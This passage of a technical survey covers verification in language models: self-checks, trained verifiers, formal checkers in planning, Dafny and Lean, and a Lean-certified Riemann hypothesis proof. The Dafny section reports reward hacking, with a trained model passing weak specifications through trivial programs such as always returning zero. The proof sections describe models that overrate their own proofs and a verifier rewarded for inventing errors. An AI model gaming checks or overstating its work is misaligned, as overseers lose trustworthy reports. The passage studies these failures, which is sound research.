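Base and trained models could be compared in two series, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Training raised solver accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. In both series, the trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. The verifier gain from self-verification fell. Both series, especially Qwen3, became better at judging answers from other model families.

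Self-verification gains fall partly because the same verifier helps less when the solver is already more accurate. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 35 points. If the solver is right 75% of the time, the gain is only 18 points. However, the solver's higher accuracy does not explain why the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers.

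In the cross-family comparison, the solvers are almost the same before and after training, so most of the improvement must come from better judging. A small part may come from counting base and trained Qwen3 models as separate families. A trained Qwen3 model therefore judges the weaker base models, while a Qwen3 base model judges the stronger trained ones, which leave less room for improvement.

### A model that has already checked its work

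Lu and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

An invented example shows how this could raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong on its first try and can recognize 20 of those errors. If it answers without checking, a later self-check rejects those 20 and accepts the other 20, for a false-positive rate of 50%. If it corrects the 20 errors while solving, the later self-check accepts all 20 remaining wrong answers, and the rate rises to 100%. The model is equally good at recognizing errors in both cases, and it can still catch them in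 other models' answers.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The search counted an output if a single phrase appeared anywhere in it, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier analyses, which found that most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. The comparison also covers only four model families, which differ in many other ways. The DeepSeek models, for instance, are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so they could have learned to imitate its phrases.

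### Stronger models make errors that are harder to find

A trained model's errors might also be harder for any verifier to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Individual cases suggest why verifiers rejected more right answers on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they could reject a right answer because it differed from their own wrong one.

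By contrast, the strength of the model that wrote the answer made little difference to how often right answers were accepted, but a large difference to how often wrong ones were rejected. The fall from 68% to 17% in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes from this study, where Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers first from Llama-3.1-8B and then from Qwen3-32B. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models' wrong solutions often contradicted themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

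A check can make up for a weaker solver. On moderately easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the stronger Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, the gains from checking peaked at about 10 points, and GPT-4o offered little advantage over a verifier with 7 billion parameters. Most of these models date from 2024, and the strong ones differ from the weak ones in size and data as well as training.

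Zhou and colleagues' result complicates the explanation based on self-checking. If training makes a solver stronger, even an unrelated verifier could miss the errors that remain.

### Do models favour their own errors?

Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were for 132 pairs of different models by converting the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and comparing the lists. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their solutions were more similar to the solver's. In cross-family pairs, the verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave the same result for those pairs. However, strong reasoning models may write in similar ways and also make subtler errors, so these correlations do not separate the effect of similarity from that of model strength.

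*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did separate them, using questions about medical images. Six small vision-language models judged the same set of wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. After adjustment for lenient verifiers and for models whose errors were easy to accept, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

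Familiarity with the earlier answer may not explain this. When the models answered the question again without seeing that answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases. A second attempt gave them no new information about the image. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower test, in which the model identified one visible difference between two possible answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on, and then looked for it without being told which answer it had given. This test caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

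Checks by other models can also supply different information. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among models from different families selected better answers on all seven benchmarks than a model's own verdicts did, and the result held when a different model wrote the answers. But this compares a panel with a single judge, so some of the advantage may come from having more judges.

The same model can still be a useful verifier if it has evidence or instructions that it lacked as the solver. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a verifier can compare conflicting attempts, concentrate on one disputed claim, look up a source, or apply a checklist built from earlier failures.

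### Why Sudoku is easier to check than a fact

Verifier gains also depend on the type of task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT than for common sense, social science and natural science questions. A verifier can check a filled Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, but it can check which enzyme breaks down a certain molecule only if it has learned the answer. A verifier trained on text similar to the solver's probably lacks the same facts the solver lacks.

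The known methods for solving Sudoku and 3SAT can take exponentially longer as the puzzles grow, while checking a solution remains quick. Lu and colleagues used only small puzzles. Each Sudoku had 12 empty cells, and each 3SAT puzzle had at most eight true-or-false variables, so a solver could try every combination (256 at most). Checking was still simpler than solving, but the results do not show how well language models would check large puzzles.

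Interpreting medical images is closer to factual recall in this respect. If a verifier misreads a scan the same way the solver did, it doesn't help that the verifier only has to answer yes or no.

### Experiments that change only the training

Comparing released models cannot show what causes any of these patterns. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in its data and design, and even a base model and its trained version can differ by several training stages, including imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning. To find the effect of one stage, researchers have to train copies of the same model with and without that stage.

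Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models, one to solve mathematics problems and the other only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in judging another model's solutions and average accuracy in solving problems from six test sets.

| Model size | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to verify | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to verify |
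|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve improved the largest model's judgement, as Feng and colleagues had found for another model of that size, but it made the middle model's worse and hardly changed the smallest's. So the cross-family improvement in released models may depend on size, or on parts of their training other than rewards for right answers. Training to verify improved judgement at every size and produced solvers about as accurate as those trained to solve. They also wrote less, with the 7-billion-parameter version using about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve.

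### Training a solver and a verifier together

Reinforcement learning already produces many solutions labelled right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, reused them to teach the same model to verify. Their method, RL^V, maximizes

J = J_RL + λ · J_verify

where J_RL is the usual objective for solving problems and λ sets the weight on verification. J_verify is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word, "Yes" or "No", when asked whether a solution is right. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 for a correct solution, that solution contributes −0.69. Raising the probability to 0.8 increases the contribution to −0.22.

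At inference time, the system uses the probability of "Yes" as each solution's score and adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three attempts at the cookie problem answer 5 with scores of 0.2 each, and two answer 6 with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 5, but the weighted vote picks 6 by 1.7 to 0.6.

For their main comparison, Sareen and colleagues trained the same model with the same reinforcement learning method but no verification objective, then asked it to judge its own solutions. RL^V reached the same accuracy with 8 to 32 times less sampling. They also report that RL^V raised accuracy on MATH by over 20% compared with the basic method when drawing many samples. With 512 samples for each version, the difference on MATH-500 was only 4%. The larger figure probably includes the benefit of sampling itself, so 4% is a better estimate of what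 training the verifier added.

Another test used the trained verifier with two solvers, a base model and a trained model. The base model was right on 34.1% of single attempts and the trained model on 58.6%. When the verifier was used to select from many solutions by each model, the base model came close to the trained one. Training and this kind of selection were therefore strong substitutes on these problems, although selection requires extra compute for every question.

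Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and some used one with 7 billion. The results also depended on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, increasing λ raised the model's accuracy as a verifier from about 50% (chance) to about 80%, but lowered its accuracy as a solver from about 54% to 35%. A related method, which compares each reward with the average of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoided most of the loss in solver accuracy.

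### Proofs that a model writes and checks

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so verification matters both in training and afterward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it more the closer its score was to theirs. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported errors were real, and included its rating in the verifier's reward.

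They then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as the reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they changed the reward to

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's verdict is to the verifier's and how highly the meta-verifier rates the model's reasons. The next table assumes the meta-verifier gives those reasons a perfect rating.

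| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best result is still a correct proof, but a model that cannot find one earns more by admitting it.

The finished model wrote 64 proofs of each competition problem, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematical experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

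This is self-verification by a strong reasoning model, the combination that gained least in Lu and colleagues' comparison. The results may differ because Shao and colleagues rewarded accurate self-criticism directly. But they did not also run the competitions with the same amount of compute and no checks, so we can't tell from the scores how much the checks contributed.

Other teams have adopted the approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that uses the same cycle of writing, checking and revising. It also reports that a model grader's average score for DeepSeekMath-V2 was 11.9 points above the human rating on the harder half of one proof benchmark, which is a reason for caution about automatic grading.

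*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it reports two ways of training the same model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One version learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning with a verifier's scores, without the reward for self-assessment. The other learned by imitating examples, more than half of which were checks of proofs. The original model and both trained versions then judged 300 difficult proofs eight times each, and each accepted a proof only if all eight of its verdicts were favourable.

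| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 12.4% | 2.9 |
| After imitating proofs and checks | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Both trained models, unanimous | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by this ratio. Reinforcement learning made the model much stricter but hardly changed the ratio, and the small difference could be due to chance. Practice at checking seems to have helped more, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results. The two trained models also caught different errors. The model trained by imitation accepted eight incorrect proofs, six of which the other model rejected.

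Checking and revising also reduced the advantage of further training. After one round, the accepted proofs from the imitation-trained model earned 70 of 210 possible points on a set of test problems, compared with 34 for the original model. After eight rounds, the scores were 147 and 145. Each model verified its own proofs, so differences in how strictly the models judged them affect these totals.

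The combined system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifier had estimated about 32 points, as had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for two problems, which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues used the same jury to decide which of the 300 proofs were correct, so their acceptance rates could contain the same kind of error.

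### Another solution or another check?

A check by a reasoning model uses computing power that could have produced more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included this cost. If a check takes r times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

S × (1 + rV)

solutions without checks. With r = 2, checking eight solutions four times each costs as much as 72 solutions. The fair alternative is therefore a majority vote over 72 solutions, although many earlier studies would have compared it with a vote over eight.

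On MATH, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting when it used a version of itself trained to verify answers. It needed 128 times as much to beat the best majority-vote result by 3.8%. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems, where it improved the success rate by up to 30% in relative terms. A verifier without that training needed up to 16 times as much computation to perform as well.

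QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, showed a similar pattern when it judged its own answers to the 2025 AIME. Self-verification matched majority voting when given four times the computation, and beat it by 2.5% when given 16 times. That gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, so it is weak evidence that self-verification still helps such a model.

When an operator does run checks, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution as compute grows. Their fitted curves imply that with ten times the compute, the operator should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. RL^V avoids most of the computation needed for checking because its verifier outputs a single word without reasoning first.

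### Which checks training replaces

Reasoning training is most likely to replace a simple second check, in which a model rereads its own answer and judges whether it is right. A model with this training may already have corrected the errors it can recognize, and a majority vote among several answers is often a better use of the same computation. There is more reason to keep the check when the model has also learned to verify answers, or when the check brings in new evidence such as a source or a recalculation.

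Training can make a model better at checking other models' work, most reliably when the training includes practice at verifying. However, a stronger solver's errors are harder for every verifier to catch. If an operator trains only the solver, a language model verifier will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Improving only the verifier should raise that share. The published comparisons do not show which effect will be larger if both change at once.

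## Planning, verified programs and proofs: results with formal verifiers

A language model that judges answers tends to accept more wrong ones when a stronger model wrote them. A sound verifier doesn't have this weakness, because its false-positive rate is always zero. The verifier gain is therefore 1 − p, where p is the share of the model's outputs that are correct. It falls from 99 percentage points for a model that succeeds 1% of the time to 1 point for a model that succeeds 99% of the time.

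The model still determines how often the system delivers an answer. Suppose a system gets seven attempts at each problem, all problems are equally hard, and the verifier accepts every correct answer. A model that succeeds 1% of the time then solves 7% of the problems, and one that succeeds 24% of the time solves 85%. Training and a sound verifier are therefore substitutes for improving the accuracy of delivered answers, but they can be strong complements for increasing the number of problems solved.

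Studies with sound verifiers can measure success precisely because a program determines whether each output meets the specification. But they cover only formally specified tasks, and they can't show whether the specification captures what people wanted.

### Models propose and verifiers decide

A planning problem gives the solver a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can check a proposed plan by simulating it, and reject it if a move is illegal or the final arrangement doesn't match the goal.

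Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but can propose plans for external verifiers to judge. In their *LLM-Modulo* framework, the model writes a plan, external critics return any faults they find, and the model tries again until the critics accept. If the critics are sound, so is the whole system, but it finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes an acceptable one.

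This argument rested partly on tests of GPT-4's abilities. Only about 12% of its plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Performance fell further when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They took this as a sign that the models were recalling similar plans from their training data. Self-criticism worsened GPT-4's results on graph colouring, where the task is to colour points so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 failed to recognize correct colourings it had already produced and replaced them with wrong ones.

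The other part was about guarantees, which even a high success rate can't provide.

Kambhampati and colleagues also saw a use for critics in training, since plans that have passed a sound critic make better training examples than plans checked only by the model itself. A model trained this way learns an approximate version of the critic's rules. Its proposals should improve, but the approximation can still be wrong about any given plan, so the critic is still needed to guarantee that a plan is correct.

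### The 2024 tests of o1-preview

o1-preview was an early test of this position because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found that it solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems, while the best earlier model solved 62.6%. When random strings replaced the names in these problems, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved almost none. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which needed at least 20 moves.

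The model also often failed to recognize impossible goals. When the researchers altered 100 small problems so that no plan could work, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. A plan checker would reject all 54 plans, but that wouldn't prove that no valid plan exists.

They then put o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in a loop with a sound verifier, usually for at most ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

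| Task | o1-preview alone | With verifier | o1-mini alone | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer Blocksworld problems | 23.6 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 12.7 | 43.6 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| Travel itineraries | 10.0 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 41.1 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4.0 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The stronger model gained more points from the verifier on four of the five tasks. Theory predicts this complementary pattern when success is rare, but the comparison is between two models rather than one model before and after training.

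The verifier's error messages probably helped as well. On the longer Blocksworld problems, the system solved 98.2% within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts, each with a 23.6% success rate, would solve about 85% if every problem were equally hard, and fewer if difficulty varied. But Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't see the model's hidden reasoning, so they couldn't tell how it used the feedback.

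The loop raised the total cost for those 110 problems from $52 to $139, but it solved so many more of them that the cost per correct plan fell from $2.00 to $1.29. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a verifier and up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while the newer and more expensive o1-mini reached 94% for $2.70 without a verifier. On this test, adding a verifier to a weaker model worked about as well as using a model trained to reason, at about the same cost.

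Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the standard Blocksworld tests in about 0.12 seconds each. A program like this is the better choice for anyone who has a complete formal description of such a problem. The case for LLM-Modulo is stronger when the request is in ordinary language or when no conventional solver covers all the requirements.

### Ability has improved, but the guarantee is still external

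o1-preview solved planning problems with freshly generated random names, which already made it hard to maintain that models only recall plans. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves described the model as an approximate reasoner. Its scores are now out of date and don't show what current models can do.

Newer results weaken the claim about self-criticism too. Kambhampati and colleagues had found that models were poor critics of their own solutions to the 24 puzzle, in which the goal is to make 24 from four numbers. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 96.1% of such puzzles when it revised its answers using its own criticism. The model may have solved most of them correctly on its first try, but it can clearly solve many of these puzzles without an external critic.

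Progress on verified software has been even faster. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving that translated the compression library zlib into Lean, a language for programs and formal proofs. The AI then proved the translated code correct for every possible input.

Even a more accurate model needs a verifier if each plan must be guaranteed correct. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small Blocksworld problems but got 13 of the 600 wrong, and a user without a plan checker had no way of knowing which 13. A better model would make fewer errors, but the user would still need a checker to identify them. Bhat and colleagues make the same point about using reinforcement learning to train agents to follow policies. Training can raise compliance, but guaranteeing it in each individual case requires a check at the time of use.

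### Checking a trace while the model writes it

LLM-Modulo checks a plan only after it is complete, which can waste computation if the first step was wrong. An agent may also have taken an irreversible action by then. The interwhen system therefore checks a single reasoning trace as the model writes it.

At intervals, the system copies the model's current state and prompts the copy to list the facts that the verifier programs need, such as the moves made so far in a maze. The verifiers check these facts while the original model keeps writing. If they find a violation, the system discards everything written since the copy was made, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution. Actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, must wait for the check.

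One rule in a simulated shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original payment method. Before a cancellation, the system extracts the order number, the original payment method and the refund destination, and a short program compares the last two. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote these programs from the policy documents.

The next table shows average success on simulated telecom support tasks in which the agent had all the customer's information from the start. None of the models had additional training for these tasks.

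| Model | Alone | With verifiers | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 32.2% | 87.7% | 55.5 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 84.3% | 37.2 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5% | 94.7% | 23.2 | 81% |

Better models gained fewer points, but the verifiers removed a similar share of their failures. When the agent had to get information by talking to a simulated customer, though, that share fell from 41% for the weakest model to 27% for the strongest. Verifiers help only with the kinds of failure their rules describe, and on harder travel tasks they removed only 6% to 7% of each model's failures. GPT-5.4's score on those tasks rose from 55.0% to 57.7%.

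Verifiers with rules taken from the telecom policy alone raised Qwen3's score only from 32.2% to 42.1%. Bhat and colleagues then examined some of the agent's runs and found requirements that the policy left out. For instance, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most two gigabytes, but the tasks required exactly two. Adding rules for these requirements raised the score to 71.1%, and a further check that the agent had completed the necessary actions raised it to 87.7%. Some of these gains may not carry over to new tasks, because the additional rules came from failures on the same benchmark.

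Vague policies caused the opposite problem. In a set of safety tests, one rule warned against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, and the verifiers applied it so cautiously that they sometimes blocked safe actions.

### When the verifier gets the wrong facts

The programs in interwhen may be exact, but they check only the facts that a model has extracted, so the system is sound only if the extraction is accurate. For example, if the extractor records the wrong card as the original payment method, a correct program will approve a refund to that card.

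Measured extraction errors were rare, affecting 0.04% of the maze states and none of about 14,600 tool calls, which have a fixed format. But at the maze rate, if errors were independent, about 4% of traces with 100 extracted states would contain at least one error. Facts could be harder to extract from free-form conversations than from mazes.

Bhat and colleagues analyse the effect of such errors by treating each step of a run as either compliant or not. If a compliant run goes wrong with probability δ at each step, and a faulty one recovers with probability γ, the long-run share of compliant steps is

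γ ÷ (γ + δ)

Checking raises the chance of recovery when it catches real violations, but false alarms can cause violations in a compliant run. The next table applies the analysis to invented numbers. The check catches 90% of violations, and its feedback repairs 60% of those. In the last column, the check also raises a false alarm on 10% of compliant steps, and half of those false alarms cause a violation.

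| Model | No check | Check without false alarms | Check with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (δ = 5%, γ = 5%) | 50.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| Strong (δ = 1%, γ = 50%) | 98.0% | 98.3% | 90.9% |

The same imperfect check helps the weak model a great deal but harms the strong one, because a better model has fewer errors to fix and more correct steps that false alarms can disrupt. An operator who keeps a check after training the model should therefore measure its false alarms again.

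Proofs can make the verifier programs more trustworthy. In one version of interwhen, the language model writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean, then the verifier, then a proof that the two agree, so people need to inspect only the specification. With these verifiers, Qwen3 scored 83.8% on the telecom tasks, close to the 87.7% it scored with verifiers that people had validated by hand.

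### Using Lean proofs as a training reward

Formal verifiers can also supply training rewards when there is no answer key. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. Other models then translate the problem and the candidate into Lean and try to prove that the answer is right. If Lean accepts a proof, every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

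If no proof turns up, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. Giving all eight attempts the same reward would teach the model nothing under GRPO, and rewarding the majority anyway would reinforce popular mistakes. The method instead uses these rewards:

attempts with the majority answer: −cα + cα²

other attempts: α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the majority's share of the attempts and c is 0.01. For each minority attempt, z is the share of the other minority attempts that gave the same answer, and z̄ is the average of z.

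Suppose four attempts at the cookie problem give 5, three give 6 and one gives 3, and the system finds no proof that the answer is 5. The reward is about +0.086 for each attempt that gave 6, −0.248 for the one that gave 3, and −0.0025 for each that gave 5. Here the correct answer, 6, is rewarded, but a wrong runner-up would be rewarded in the same way, because Lean hasn't checked it either.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, which include mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

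| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote checked by proof | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

Proof-checked rewards worked about as well as rewards from an answer key. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded the majority answer after a failed proof, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.2 and it solved no AIME 2024 problems. With several attempts per problem, the models trained with the full method scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher in mathematics than the models trained with an answer key. A later verifier would therefore have more correct answers to select, although the study didn't test one.

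In training, 15.5% of the answers that the system accepted using Lean were wrong, compared with 24.1% for the language model judge. Chen and colleagues trace their system's errors to the steps before the proof check, such as translation. If the formal problem differs from the original question, Lean may correctly verify an answer to the wrong problem. The complete system is therefore not a sound verifier of answers to questions in English, even though the proof checker is sound for the statement it receives.

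### Programs that met the wrong specification

This gap can appear even when training involves no translation. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer specifies what a function must achieve, and software tries to prove that the code achieves it for every input. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for programs that passed this check and gave partial credit for programs that compiled but failed it.

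The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had risen from 0.595 to 0.752. This divergence is a common sign of over-optimization, in which further training improves performance only on the training tasks.

A more serious problem was that the model's programs could satisfy their specifications without doing any useful calculation. One task was to do a calculation about packing cowbells, but the formal specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned zero. Another was to find the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that computed this area, so the model simply called the function. Dafny was right to accept both programs because they satisfied their specifications.

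Tan examined only five held-out tasks in detail, so the share of the improvement that came from such shortcuts is unknown. For the next run, Claude Opus 4.5 rated a broader collection of 2,334 tasks, and Tan removed those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, leaving 1,149. On the new held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The cleaner tasks gave a more meaningful reward, but success was so rare that the model had less to learn from.

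In a third run, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages between them. The share of held-out tasks with a verified program rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed too, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

The model mostly learned to write better first attempts. In 320 recorded runs on held-out tasks, it succeeded on the first attempt 87 times, and it succeeded after an error message in only 3 of the other 233 runs. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model ended up submitting empty or nearly empty code. Even when a verifier identifies an error exactly, the model may not be able to repair it.

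### Using a verifier to guide a search

Tan also tested verifier feedback without further training, this time in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex revised complete solutions using Lean's error messages and solved 12 of 26 programming tasks that an initial run had failed to solve.

A more elaborate system split each proof into smaller claims, checked them separately and combined them. For a program that joins two lists, it proved that the result had the right length, its first part matched the first list and the rest matched the second. With another component that chose which failed attempts to pursue, the system solved 18 tasks. Its recorded cost was $133, compared with $19 for the simpler method, so the extra cost was about $19 for each additional task solved. A different version solved 17 tasks for $44.

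Splitting up the problem wasn't enough by itself. An early version that allowed little repair solved 7 tasks, and adding repairs guided by Lean's feedback raised this to 14. Giving the simpler method direct access to search and diagnostic tools reduced its score from 12 to 6.

The gains disappeared on proofs derived from a real cryptography library. The simpler method solved 3 of 30 tasks, or 5 with tools, while the elaborate system solved 2. These differences are too small to rank the methods. But nearly all of the model's attempts failed, so even a sound verifier can leave a user with very few answers.

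### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The function is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

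Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Nobody could have refereed a text of that length in the usual way.

Lean records every logical step of a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the steps. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out that people can also export a proof and check it with independent software.

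The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks that each guard against a different kind of failure, and he describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

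| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Missing or broken parts | All 175,187 compiled |
| List the axioms that the theorems use | Hidden assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through the kernel again | Code that got around the kernel the first time | The kernel accepted every file |
| Use a second, independently written kernel | A bug in the first kernel | No errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems |

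Such precautions are sensible because proof software has bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

The proof also extends to the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, and Rubinstein also checked that result. A single success can't show how often such searches fail, and Alpöge worked with Claude for months to find the proof. But it is a strong example of combining an extremely capable model with an external verifier. Claude's ability made the proof possible, and Lean let other people accept it within a day without relying on Claude's judgement.

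### Whether the formal statement is the right one

None of the four checks can determine whether the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement covered real zeros instead of complex ones, it would be true for a simple reason, because the zeta function has no real zeros apart from the trivial ones. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the Riemann hypothesis would remain open.

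In this case, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers launched in June 2026, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Mathlib version, and a second tool gave the same result. This rules out a changed definition in the new code that would have made the theorem easier to prove.

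People still have to read the Mathlib statement and decide whether it expresses what Riemann meant. According to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had made this the first of four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof eight days before the announcement. Rubinstein's page on the checks shows the formal theorems with an explanation of why they match the usual hypotheses. Checking the statements is manageable because they are short, even though the proof is enormous.

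A correct formal proof also doesn't validate a written argument that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's announced result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. The paper showed that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. A reader who trusted the written proof because of the Lean certificate would be relying on an unchecked argument.

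Ordinary review is slow and uncertain by comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

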